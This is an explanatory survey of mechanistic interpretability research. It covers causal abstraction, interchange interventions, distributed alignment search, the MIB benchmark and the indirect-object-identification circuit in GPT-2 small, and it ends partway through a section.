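# Do large language models contain robust, discoverable abstract causal structures?

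## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers choose the training data and procedure, but training produces billions of numbers with no description of how the model gets from a question to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how the model does this by measuring and altering what happens between input and output. Researchers in this field have found parts of language models that behave like small, readable algorithms. They disagree about whether models mostly work this way or do so only on a few well-defined tasks that happen to have simple solutions.

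A test case in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) makes the disagreement concrete. A model reads that "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", and must say which city Bob lives in. A capable model answers Bangkok.

The model might do so by following a rule, which is to find the country that goes with the person in the question and output its capital. This rule would work for any names in any order. Or the model might rely on many narrow associations, such as a preference for the last country in the text or for the first country mentioned after the person's name. On this prompt, all of these give Bangkok. A question about Alice exposes the preference for the last country, and a cleverer prompt would expose the next shortcut. But a large enough set of associations can pass every test anyone thinks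 to write, which is why researchers want to look inside the model.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the stream after layer ℓ is therefore a plain sum:

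h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are the vectors added by the two kinds of component in each layer. The formula omits a rescaling step that slightly complicates working out each component's contribution. Because the result is a sum, a researcher can isolate, delete, or replace one component's contribution.

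"Attn" stands for a layer's attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately and seem to do much of the factual recall. In Bob's case, some attention head has to carry something from the word "Thailand" towards the end of the question, since no other component moves information between positions. An MLP layer probably handles the step from Thailand to Bangkok. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Studies often report the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer (here, Bangkok minus Paris).

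A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. They test such a claim mainly with two operations. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see what stops working. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces an internal activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input.

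Feng and Steinhardt used this kind of swap. They ran the model on a text like the one about Alice and Bob and stored the residual stream, then did the same with a second text about other people and countries. In every layer, they overwrote the stored vectors at the first country with those of the corresponding country in the second text, replacing France with Italy, for example. They froze the vectors at the remaining names and countries so that nothing else in the stored text could adjust, then asked the model about each person. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, the answer for Alice changed to the new country and the answer for Bob stayed the same. This supports the claim that the vectors at the word "France" hold the country's identity in a form the rest of the network uses. An ablation at the same place would have shown only that the word matters.

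### The question, word by word

Do large language models contain robust, discoverable abstract causal structures? Nearly every word there needs a test of its own.

An abstract description consists of variables and rules and doesn't mention neurons. For example, the variables might be "the person in the question" and "the country paired with that person", with a rule stating how the second depends on the first. "Head 9 in layer 14 attends to the word Thailand" may be true and useful, but it isn't abstract, because it describes a part of one model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sets a demanding standard, defining an algorithm as essentially a complete causal graph that explains how the model will generalise. The test is therefore whether someone who has only the abstract description can predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

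Where the variables sit in the network is a separate, difficult question. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for a variable in a direction, or a small set of directions, within the residual stream. The variables may also not exist. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that circuit researchers assume task-specific circuits exist, and that nobody knows how far this assumption holds.

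To count as causal, a structure must affect the model's behaviour, not just correlate with it. If a classifier can read Bob's country off the residual stream, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort evidence by the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. They argue that interpretability papers often gather evidence on one rung but word their conclusions as if it came from a higher one. For example, if researchers ablate a circuit and the behaviour changes, they have learned the effect of that ablation on the prompts they tested, but the behaviour may still have other sources.

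The usual measure of causal importance is the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues write as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is some score of the output on input x. The first term is the score when the internal variable z keeps its natural value z₁, and the second is the score after a researcher sets z to z₂. A large indirect effect shows that z matters. An abstract causal structure has to do better than that, because the description names the new answer beforehand. Set "the person in the question" to Alice, and the model should output Paris. If the logit for Bangkok falls and nothing sensible rises in its place, the description has failed. When a simple model passes such tests for all its variables, with each one matched to some part of the network, Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls it a causal abstraction of the network.

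A structure can be robust in one way and not in others. It may hold for new inputs, such as other names, more than two people, longer texts or different phrasing. Feng and Steinhardt found a limit of this kind in a question-answering task that the models solve by another mechanism. A structure may also hold across training runs. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) raises the question of whether two teams using the same architecture and dataset, but different random starting values, would get the same attention heads. Finally, a structure may hold across different models, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) provides a usable standard for this. A finding counts as replicated in another model if the same intervention pushes the output in the same direction, with an interval that excludes zero, while a matched control has no effect beyond noise. This standard is fairly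 lenient because the effects must match in direction but not in size.

A structure is discoverable if people can find it without knowing the answer first, with a feasible amount of work, and by a search that finds nothing when there is nothing to find. This requirement is easy to overlook because published structures have, by definition, already been found. Feng and Steinhardt designed swaps to test a guess about how the model pairs people with countries, but for most of what a model does, nobody has a guess to test. The amount of work also becomes a problem as models grow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that patching experiments scale quadratically with the number of components, so ten times as many components require about a hundred times as many experiments. It concludes that circuit analysis does not scale to models with hundreds of billions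 of parameters.

One way around the problem is to train models that are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections and produced circuits that people can follow. Keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge, and the LLaMA model above has far more parameters than that.

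The last term, "large", can describe the model or the structure. A structure found in a large model may account for only one narrow task and a small part of the computation, while a description of a toy network might cover nearly everything the network does. Progress on one kind of size doesn't imply much progress on the other, and people usually hope for both. Parameter count measures the size of the model, but the size of a structure is harder to measure. A reasonable test is how many different tasks a single description covers, and how much of the model's behaviour it predicts on each.

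### The same algorithm in different parts

Two models can carry out the same algorithm with different components, and similar-looking components can serve different algorithms. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) distinguishes four ways networks might be alike: they might produce the same outputs (functional universality), go through the same steps (algorithmic), hold the same information in their activations (representational), or contain individual components with the same specialised roles (implementation). For example, networks trained to sort strings all produce sorted output, but they may use different sorting algorithms. Barez and colleagues use two broader categories. Under weak universality, models share algorithms, and under strong universality they also share internal representations. There is better evidence for weak universality.

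For example, small networks can learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Researchers found qualitatively different circuits in networks trained under different settings, and sometimes several in one network. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a single scheme at the level of the whole network, across architectures and training runs. The scheme is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers.

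The coarser a description, the more models fit it. For example, "computes the right sum" fits every network that has learned to add. Finding that models share an algorithm is therefore informative only if the algorithm is described in enough detail to predict what particular interventions will do.

Even matching components across models is difficult. Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so "the same head" in another model has to mean one at a similar depth or with similar connections to other heads. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of program code and found that they had circuits for the same content but placed and organised them differently. With only two models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training data or random initialisation.

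### What scale might do

Many researchers expect larger models to be cleaner inside and more like one another. This is reasonable, because a small model may have to rely on shortcuts, while a larger one has room for the general rule, which works on more text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues gave the best-known version of this view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They found that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distance between data points more similarly, and conjectured that all of them are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Feng and Steinhardt's results fit this view on a smaller scale. They found their pairing mechanism in every sufficiently large model of two families, and it worked more faithfully in the larger ones.

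Later work has weakened the convergence result. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with model size even when two sets of representations are unrelated. For one standard score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), the chance level grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width of the representation and n is the number of samples. Depth also inflates scores, because studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs to choose from, and this rises to 6,400 for two 80-layer models. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance similarity by shuffling the samples, then corrected for it. Most of the convergence on global measures disappeared, but agreement about which items lie close together remained. *What Converges in the Platonic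 Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relational structure does converge globally, though agreement weakens as the comparison becomes stricter about exact distances.

All of this concerns how models arrange their inputs, which is different from how they compute with them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.875 between models' representations before the point of decision and 0.274 after it. Chance similarity presumably inflates both figures, so the drop is probably more informative than either figure alone. The drop suggests that models can encode a question similarly and then process it differently.

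The opposite expectation is that scale makes structure redundant and diffuse. Next-word prediction doesn't reward a tidy layout, and a model with spare capacity can do the same job in many places. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes the field's standard assumption that larger models spread a computation over more components and are harder to study with the precise ablations that make small circuits legible. The history recounted by Mueller and colleagues offers some support. Researchers in the 1990s extracted explicit rules from neural networks, until the networks grew and the rule lists became too long to read. Venkatesh's tests on six models of up to 7 billion parameters suggest that the design of the attention heads matters more than size, though the two model families tested also differ in training data.

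The evidence would favour cleaner structure if, as models grew, one fixed abstract description predicted the results of interventions more accurately, on more kinds of input and in more independently trained models. It would favour diffuse structure if researchers had to ablate more and more heads to break a behaviour, different inputs drew on different heads, and the shortest adequate description got longer.

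The hope and the worry could both be right, since the hope is mostly about algorithms and the worry is mostly about components. Suppose eight heads in a large model do the copying that one head does in a small model. Ablating any one of the eight would have little effect, and the circuit would look diffuse. Swapping the whole residual stream at the word "France" would still work as well as it does in the small model, because it replaces what all eight heads read. Ablation counts alone therefore cannot settle whether the large model contains an abstract causal structure.

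The answer matters to anyone who has to check what a model computes. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. If the refusal depends on something like a concept of toxicity, it will probably carry over to new requests. If it depends on the mention of particular demographic groups, the model will block harmless requests and let harmful ones through, and a fixed set of test prompts may not reveal the difference. Inspecting the model's internals could reveal it, but how much that inspection helps with other models depends on what the models share. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that whether circuits recur across models determines what form of circuits research makes sense. If algorithms recur but components do not, an auditor knows what to look for but has to find it again in each model. If neither recurs, the auditor has to start over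 with every new model, and perhaps whenever an old one is retrained.

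## How is it tested whether a model carries out an abstract algorithm?

Causal abstraction requires a network and a simple model of the algorithm to respond in the same way when matching variables are changed. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test for neural networks and explained it using the sum of three numbers.

### A simple model and a map

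Suppose a network takes three numbers a, b and c and outputs a + b + c. We can't tell from correct answers alone whether it adds a and b first, adds b and c first, or combines all three in one step. The hypothesis to test is that it adds a and b, then adds c.

Written as a causal model, the hypothesis has three input variables, one intermediate variable S and an output O, with a rule for each variable that depends on others:

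S = a + b

O = S + c

The network is also a causal model, but a much larger one. Its variables are activations, and its rules are the computations in each layer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an alignment map between the two models. The map assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of network variables, and leaves out network variables that correspond to nothing in the simple model. It also translates the activations in each group into a value of the simple variable. For S, the map might pick out the layer 6 residual stream at the second number, and list which vectors there stand for 3, which for 9, and so on.

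The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network under this map if two routes always lead to the same place. A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate first and intervene on the simple model:

τ(N_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

N is the network, H the simple model, x an input, i an intervention and τ the translation. The equation has to hold for every input and for every intervention that has a counterpart in H. The network may still be much messier than H. For instance, the location of S may contain traces of c that a classifier can detect, but the abstraction still holds as long as those traces don't affect the output.

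A researcher could set the activations to any numbers, but this might put the network into a state that no input produces, and nobody would know which value of S that state stands for. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because the new activations come from a real run. The vector produced on the input (4, 5, 6) stands for S = 9 because S is 9 on that input, so nobody has to write out the translation from vectors to values of S by hand. If two inputs with different values of S produced the same vector, the translation would be contradictory, and the abstraction would fail under that map.

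### The test in numbers

For example, the original input, or base, could be (1, 2, 3) and the other input, or source, could be (4, 5, 6). Without intervention, the network outputs 6 for the base and 15 for the source. In the simple model, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Replacing the base's S with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12.

The researcher now runs the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrites the activations at the proposed location with those from the (4, 5, 6) run, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the output is 12, the prediction holds for this pair. Since 12 isn't the correct answer for either input, the network can't have produced it by repeating a total it had already computed.

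If the output is still 6, the swap had no effect, perhaps because the network doesn't use this location or keeps another copy of S elsewhere. If the output is 15, everything the answer depends on passes through the location, including c. If the output is some unrelated number, the location may hold only part of S, or the swap may have disrupted the network in some other way. A single failure rules out an exact abstraction under this map, but the same algorithm might still fit under a different map.

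A single success proves little, and this pair of inputs is a poor choice. A location that held b + c would also give 12, because 1 + 11 = 12, and so would one that held a + c. Using (4, 7, 2) as the source separates all the cases:

| What the swapped location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
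| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 5 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 8 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

Even with the better source, a location that stores a and b separately rather than their sum passes every one of these tests for S, because the swap replaces both numbers at once. To find out whether the model has already added them there, a researcher has to look for a separate part of the location where swapping changes a alone.

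Trained networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report the share that succeed, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N_(L←x′)(x) = H_(S←x′)(x)]

The sum runs over a set D of input pairs, each with a base x and a source x′. N_(L←x′)(x) is the network's output on x when the activations at location L are replaced with those from x′, and H_(S←x′)(x) is the simple model's output after the matching swap at S. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the outputs agree for 830 of 1,000 pairs, IIA is 0.83. If the base and source are the same in every pair, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the two models give the same answers.

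According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable would mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. In practice, the score covers only the pairs in D. It also has to be compared with a baseline, because on a yes-or-no task a meaningless swap will agree with the simple model about half the time.

### Variables spread over many neurons

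The 2021 method tested candidate locations one at a time and required each variable to have its own set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number of candidates quickly becomes too large to search, and that there is no reason to expect a network to keep its variables in separate neurons.

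A tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, illustrates the second problem. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of p and q. The network adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. Its output is correct for all four possible inputs.

Now let p = 0 and q = 1 in the base, let both be 1 in the source, and swap p. The simple model gives "true". Swapping the first neuron brings the network's result to about −0.26, which is "false", because the second neuron still contains some of the old p. The network therefore doesn't implement the simple model when judged neuron by neuron. But if the researcher first rotates the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees, one coordinate is exactly p and the other exactly q. Swapping the p coordinate and rotating the pair forward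 again gives 0.08, which is "true", so the earlier failure came from the choice of axes.

Here the designers knew the angle. For a trained network nobody does, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher records the vector h at some location on the base input and h′ on the source input. An orthogonal matrix R, which amounts to a rotation, expresses both in new coordinates. The method swaps some of these coordinates, rotates the result back, and lets the network continue from there:

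h* = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rh + m ∘ Rh′]

The mask m is 1 for the coordinates that come from the source and 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A cross-entropy loss then measures how far the network's output is from the simple model's prediction, and gradient descent adjusts R to reduce this loss over many pairs. The network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some coordinates left over for activity unrelated to the hypothesised variables.

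Training favors rotations that agree with the hypothesis, so agreement on the training pairs is weak evidence. The rotation also has to work on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

On two small tasks, Geiger and colleagues found rotations that gave an IIA of 100%. In one, a network was given four objects and had to decide whether the first two and the last two were either both matching pairs or both non-matching pairs. In the other, a language model they had fine-tuned for the task judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. The hypothesised variable in this task was whether one of the differing words entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

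These two perfect scores meant different things. In the matching task, the part of the network that stood for "the first two are equal" could not be split into one part for each object, so the network had computed the relation and dropped the objects themselves. In the sentence task, the supposed entailment variable could be split into one part for each word, so the network had stored the two words together but had not yet compared them. This is the same ambiguity as storing a and b side by side.

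### Alpaca and the price tags

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended this line of work to a general-purpose language model, Alpaca, which is a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Each prompt gave Alpaca two amounts and a price, and told it to say yes if the price was between the two amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly without any special training for the task.

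In ordinary DAS, someone must decide in advance how many rotated coordinates a variable takes up. Trying every possible number for a vector with 1,024 entries could take 1,024 separate searches. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, also learns this number. Its mask is soft at first, so each coordinate can come partly from the base and partly from the source. The mask hardens during training until each coordinate comes entirely from one or the other. In the successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the space.

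They wrote down four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly, and searched for the variables of each in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers:

| Candidate algorithm | Variable to locate | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
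| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | Both limits together, as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary models fit well and are compatible, since the left-boundary model describes one half of the other and leaves the upper limit unexplained. The other two score 0.70 and 0.72, but a random rotation already scores about 0.60. IIA can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy of 85% because a swap sometimes puts Alpaca into a state from which it answers better.

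Wu and colleagues then kept the learned rotation and changed the prompt. They trained a rotation for the left-boundary model on the limits $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 and $5.51, and IIA went from 0.94 to 0.95. For the two-boundary model, putting irrelevant text before the instruction lowered IIA only to 0.83, and asking for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" lowered it to the same value. With the changed answer words, the loss was concentrated in the top layers at the last token, where the model is presumably already preparing to output a particular word. If the rotation had only found a way to make the word "yes" more or less likely, it should have failed the test with "True" and "False".

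They also ran the search on a LLaMA network with random weights, which can't do the task. Boundless DAS still reached an IIA of up to 69%, against 66% for always giving the most common answer. It also found directions that made this network output "dog" or "give". On the changed prompts, though, IIA fell to zero. They concluded that the search can pick up causal structure that exists by chance, and that very large models may contain more of it. The tests with changed prompts are therefore much better evidence for the boundary checks in Alpaca than the first table of scores.

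These results cover one narrow task in one model from 2023. Within that task, the boundary variables meet a fairly strict standard, because the same rotation predicts the results of swaps under new limits, new surrounding text and new answer words.

### Searching for components instead

In DAS, the researcher starts with an algorithm and then looks for where in the model it might be carried out, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls "what-then-where". Circuit discovery usually works in the opposite direction. The researcher chooses a behaviour, searches for the components and connections that produce it, and then tries to work out what they compute.

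The most direct automatic way to find a circuit is to patch each connection in turn and record how much the output changes. The connections with the largest effects form the circuit. Each connection requires a separate run of the network, so the method soon takes too much computation as models grow.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a is an activation on the base input, a′ the same activation on the other input, and m a score such as the logit difference, then

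effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a shows how the score responds to a very small change in a. The formula extrapolates that response over the whole distance to a′, though the response often changes along the way. A refinement with integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between a and a′, which requires a few more runs. Other methods learn a mask over all connections together, with training that penalizes the number of connections kept and minimizes the change in the output.

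To compare such methods, researchers need a common measure of success. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(N) is the full network's score, m(C) the score when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) the score with every component ablated. A circuit that restores nothing has f = 0, and one that matches the full network has f = 1. Since a bigger circuit can usually match the network better, they compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1. A smaller area is better. They also report the area under the curve, which suits a different purpose. It favours components that help with the task, whereas a full explanation must include those that get in the way.

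Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the area was 0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.01 in Llama-3.1 8B, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits. On grade-school science questions, a more realistic test, the area in the Llama model was 0.11 for the easy set and 0.22 for the hard set.

Exact patching performed erratically, though it should be the gold standard here. On the names task it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the true connections worse than a random ordering did. Exact patching takes more compute, so it was run on fewer examples, which may partly explain the erratic results. A more fundamental problem is that it measures each connection alone, and the effect of removing many connections together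 isn't the sum of their separate effects.

A faithful circuit narrows down which parts of the model perform a computation, but it doesn't provide an abstract description of that computation. Somebody still has to propose that a group of heads computes, say, a position in a list, and test that with swaps. DAS can confirm or reject proposed variables, but only those that somebody has already thought of.

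### What MIB found about causal variables

MIB has two tracks, one for circuits and one for causal variables. Both use four tasks: the names task, one- and two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and the science questions. The causal-variable track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. A private test set keeps entrants from tuning their methods to the answers.

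For the multiple-choice questions, the simple model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question labels its options A, B, C and D and the fourth is correct, while the source labels them K, M, P and T and the second is correct. Swapping in the source's value for the position variable should make the network answer B, while swapping in its value for the answer variable should make it answer M. The test can tell the two variables apart because the source changes both the letters and the correct position.

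The benchmark compares several ways of dividing up a vector. DAS learns its directions with the help of the simple model. A second approach keeps the ordinary neurons and learns only which of them to swap. A third does the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns, without any hypothesis about the task, to rewrite each activation vector using a few active features out of a very large set. Researchers had hoped that these features would be the natural units of a model's computation. The crudest approach swaps the whole vector. These are the IIA scores in Llama-3.1, in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

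| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer (multiple choice) | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the answer (easy science questions) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

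DAS does best in each row, and the autoencoder features do no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage because it alone builds its directions for the variable under test, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for methods that don't. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fair, since the same procedure selects from both. Training an autoencoder gained nothing here, at least for variables that researchers already had in mind. An autoencoder might still be useful for suggesting variables that nobody has thought of, which this benchmark doesn't measure.

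The last row of the table shows the results for a plausible guess that mostly failed, which was that models carry digits when they add. People add 17 and 25 by carrying a one from the units to the tens. If the network does the same, then replacing its carried digit with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama-3.1 showed only faint signs of this, and Gemma-2 stayed at chance. The models may not carry at all, or they may store the carried digit in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. Wu and colleagues had warned that a failed search with their method doesn't prove the structure is missing. Still, it is reassuring that DAS can find almost nothing even when a task has such an obvious textbook algorithm.

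Entrants to a later competition on the same benchmark improved on these scores. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods with non-linear maps located causal variables substantially better. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions improved the results for circuits. The gain from non-linear maps is harder to interpret, because an unrestricted map may be able to fit almost any algorithm to a network.

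### When no single simple model fits

An IIA of 70% could mean that the simple model is right about most inputs, or that it is misleading because the network does something else. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied this using the three-number sum in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Then they used DAS to search each of the network's 12 layers for seven possible intermediate variables: each number alone, each sum of two, and the total.

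Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be found separately, so no addition had taken place. By layer 11, only the total remained. The change was gradual across the layers in between, where every informative hypothesis was only partly accurate. The hypothesis that the model computes the sum of the first two numbers was more accurate than the hypotheses for the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at the second number it has access to the first but not the third.

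The variable for the total scored 100% in every layer, but this doesn't explain how the model computes the total. The search covered the residual stream at all token positions together, so in effect it swapped everything the answer depended on, and any network that adds correctly would pass.

Pîslar and colleagues propose using different simple models for different inputs. A combined model might describe the network as adding a and b first on some inputs, and b and c first on others. They assign inputs that fit neither description to the trivial model, which specifies only that the network gets the right total. They call the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model the strength of the hypothesis. Strength trades off against faithfulness. Using the trivial model for every input gives perfect faithfulness but no strength, while using non-trivial models for every input risks being wrong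 about many of them.

To divide the inputs among the simple models, they run the swaps for every pair of inputs under each model. For each model, they start with the inputs whose swap results match it most often and add more until the average IIA would fall below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest of these sets to its model, then repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.

In layer 7 of the adding network, combinations covered more inputs than any single model when the threshold was 0.9 or higher, but not at 0.8. On a second task, with logical expressions built from "and", "or" and "not", no single model covered more than half of the inputs at 100% IIA, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

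Part of the gain comes from the procedure itself, which assigns inputs to models using the results of the same swaps that it then scores. The logic task also has only 64 possible inputs. With enough simple models to choose from, some division of the inputs will fit well even if it corresponds to nothing in the network. A combined model can predict what happens on a new input only if it includes a rule for deciding in advance which part applies. A later three-part account of how language models retrieve entities is an attempt to supply such a rule.

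## What is the indirect object identification circuit?

The names task in the MIB benchmark comes from one of the most studied cases in the field. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain from end to end how a language model finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

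The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and about 120 million parameters, so it is tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues proposed that it follows three steps:

1. Find the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Suppress the name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They tested the model on 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates and 100 common first names. It gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Later measurements are lower, partly because some of them require the right name to score higher than every other word, not just the other name. Mueller and colleagues report 92% accuracy, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80%, and Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal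 Structure*, reports that the right name came first on only 13% of prompts.

### Tracing the answer backwards

An ordinary interchange intervention on an attention head changes everything computed after it. If the answer changes, the result doesn't show whether the head acted on the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate direct from indirect effects. It measures how much one component, the sender, affects another, the receiver, along paths that don't pass through any other attention head.

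The method needs a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name is repeated here, so nothing in the sentence favours one answer. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store what every head outputs.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but replace the sender's output with its output from the three-name sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
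3. Run the original sentence a last time, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after the receiver respond normally.

If the logit difference falls, the receiver was getting useful information directly from the sender. Step 2 recomputes the MLP layers, so "directly" includes any route through an MLP.

Wang and colleagues first used the final logits as the receiver and found the heads that write the answer. They then made those heads the receivers, looked for what fed into them, and continued back towards the input. At each stage they could also test which part of a head was affected. A head compares a query from its current position with a key from each earlier position, attends most to the positions that match best, and copies a value from them. A sender can therefore change which positions a head attends to by altering the head's query or keys, or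 change what the head copies by altering its values.

### Seven kinds of head

The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes. Counting each head only at the positions where it matters, they make up 1.1% of all the pairs of head and position in the model. For the sentence about Mary and John, the classes work as follows:

| Class (number of heads) | Position where it acts | What it attends to | What it writes |
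|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2) | "went", just after the first "John" | The first "John" | That the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token (3) | The second "John" | The first "John" | That the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction (4) | The second "John" | "went" | The same information, by another route |
| S-inhibition (4) | "to", the last word | The second "John" | A signal to look away from "John" |
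| Name mover (3) | "to" | "Mary" | The name it attends to, which raises that name's logit |
| Backup name mover (8) | "to" | Mostly "Mary", but it varies | Little, until the name movers are gone |
| Negative name mover (2) | "to" | "Mary" | The opposite of a name mover, which lowers the name's logit |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the second clause, John.

Previous-token and induction heads work as a pair. Researchers already knew that this pair helps a model that has seen "A B" predict B when A appears again. The previous-token head records at B that the preceding token was A, and the induction head at the new A uses that record to attend to B. In the IOI sentence, the induction head at the second "John" attends to "went" in the same way, but the circuit uses the match only to locate the first "John", not to predict "went".

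Wang and colleagues tested some of these roles on sequences of random tokens repeated in the same order, which removed the cues from names and grammar. Two of the three duplicate-token heads were among the three heads in the whole model that attended most strongly to a token's earlier occurrence. Two of the four induction heads were among the top five for attending to the token after that occurrence. The other heads in both classes showed these patterns less clearly, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head turns its match into information about position.

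The name movers were easier to confirm. They attended to the right name with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues tested whether they copy it by taking the vector for a name early in the network, applying a head's copying weights to it, and converting the result to logits. For the name movers, the name appeared among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The same test with the sign reversed gave 98% for the negative name movers.

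### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

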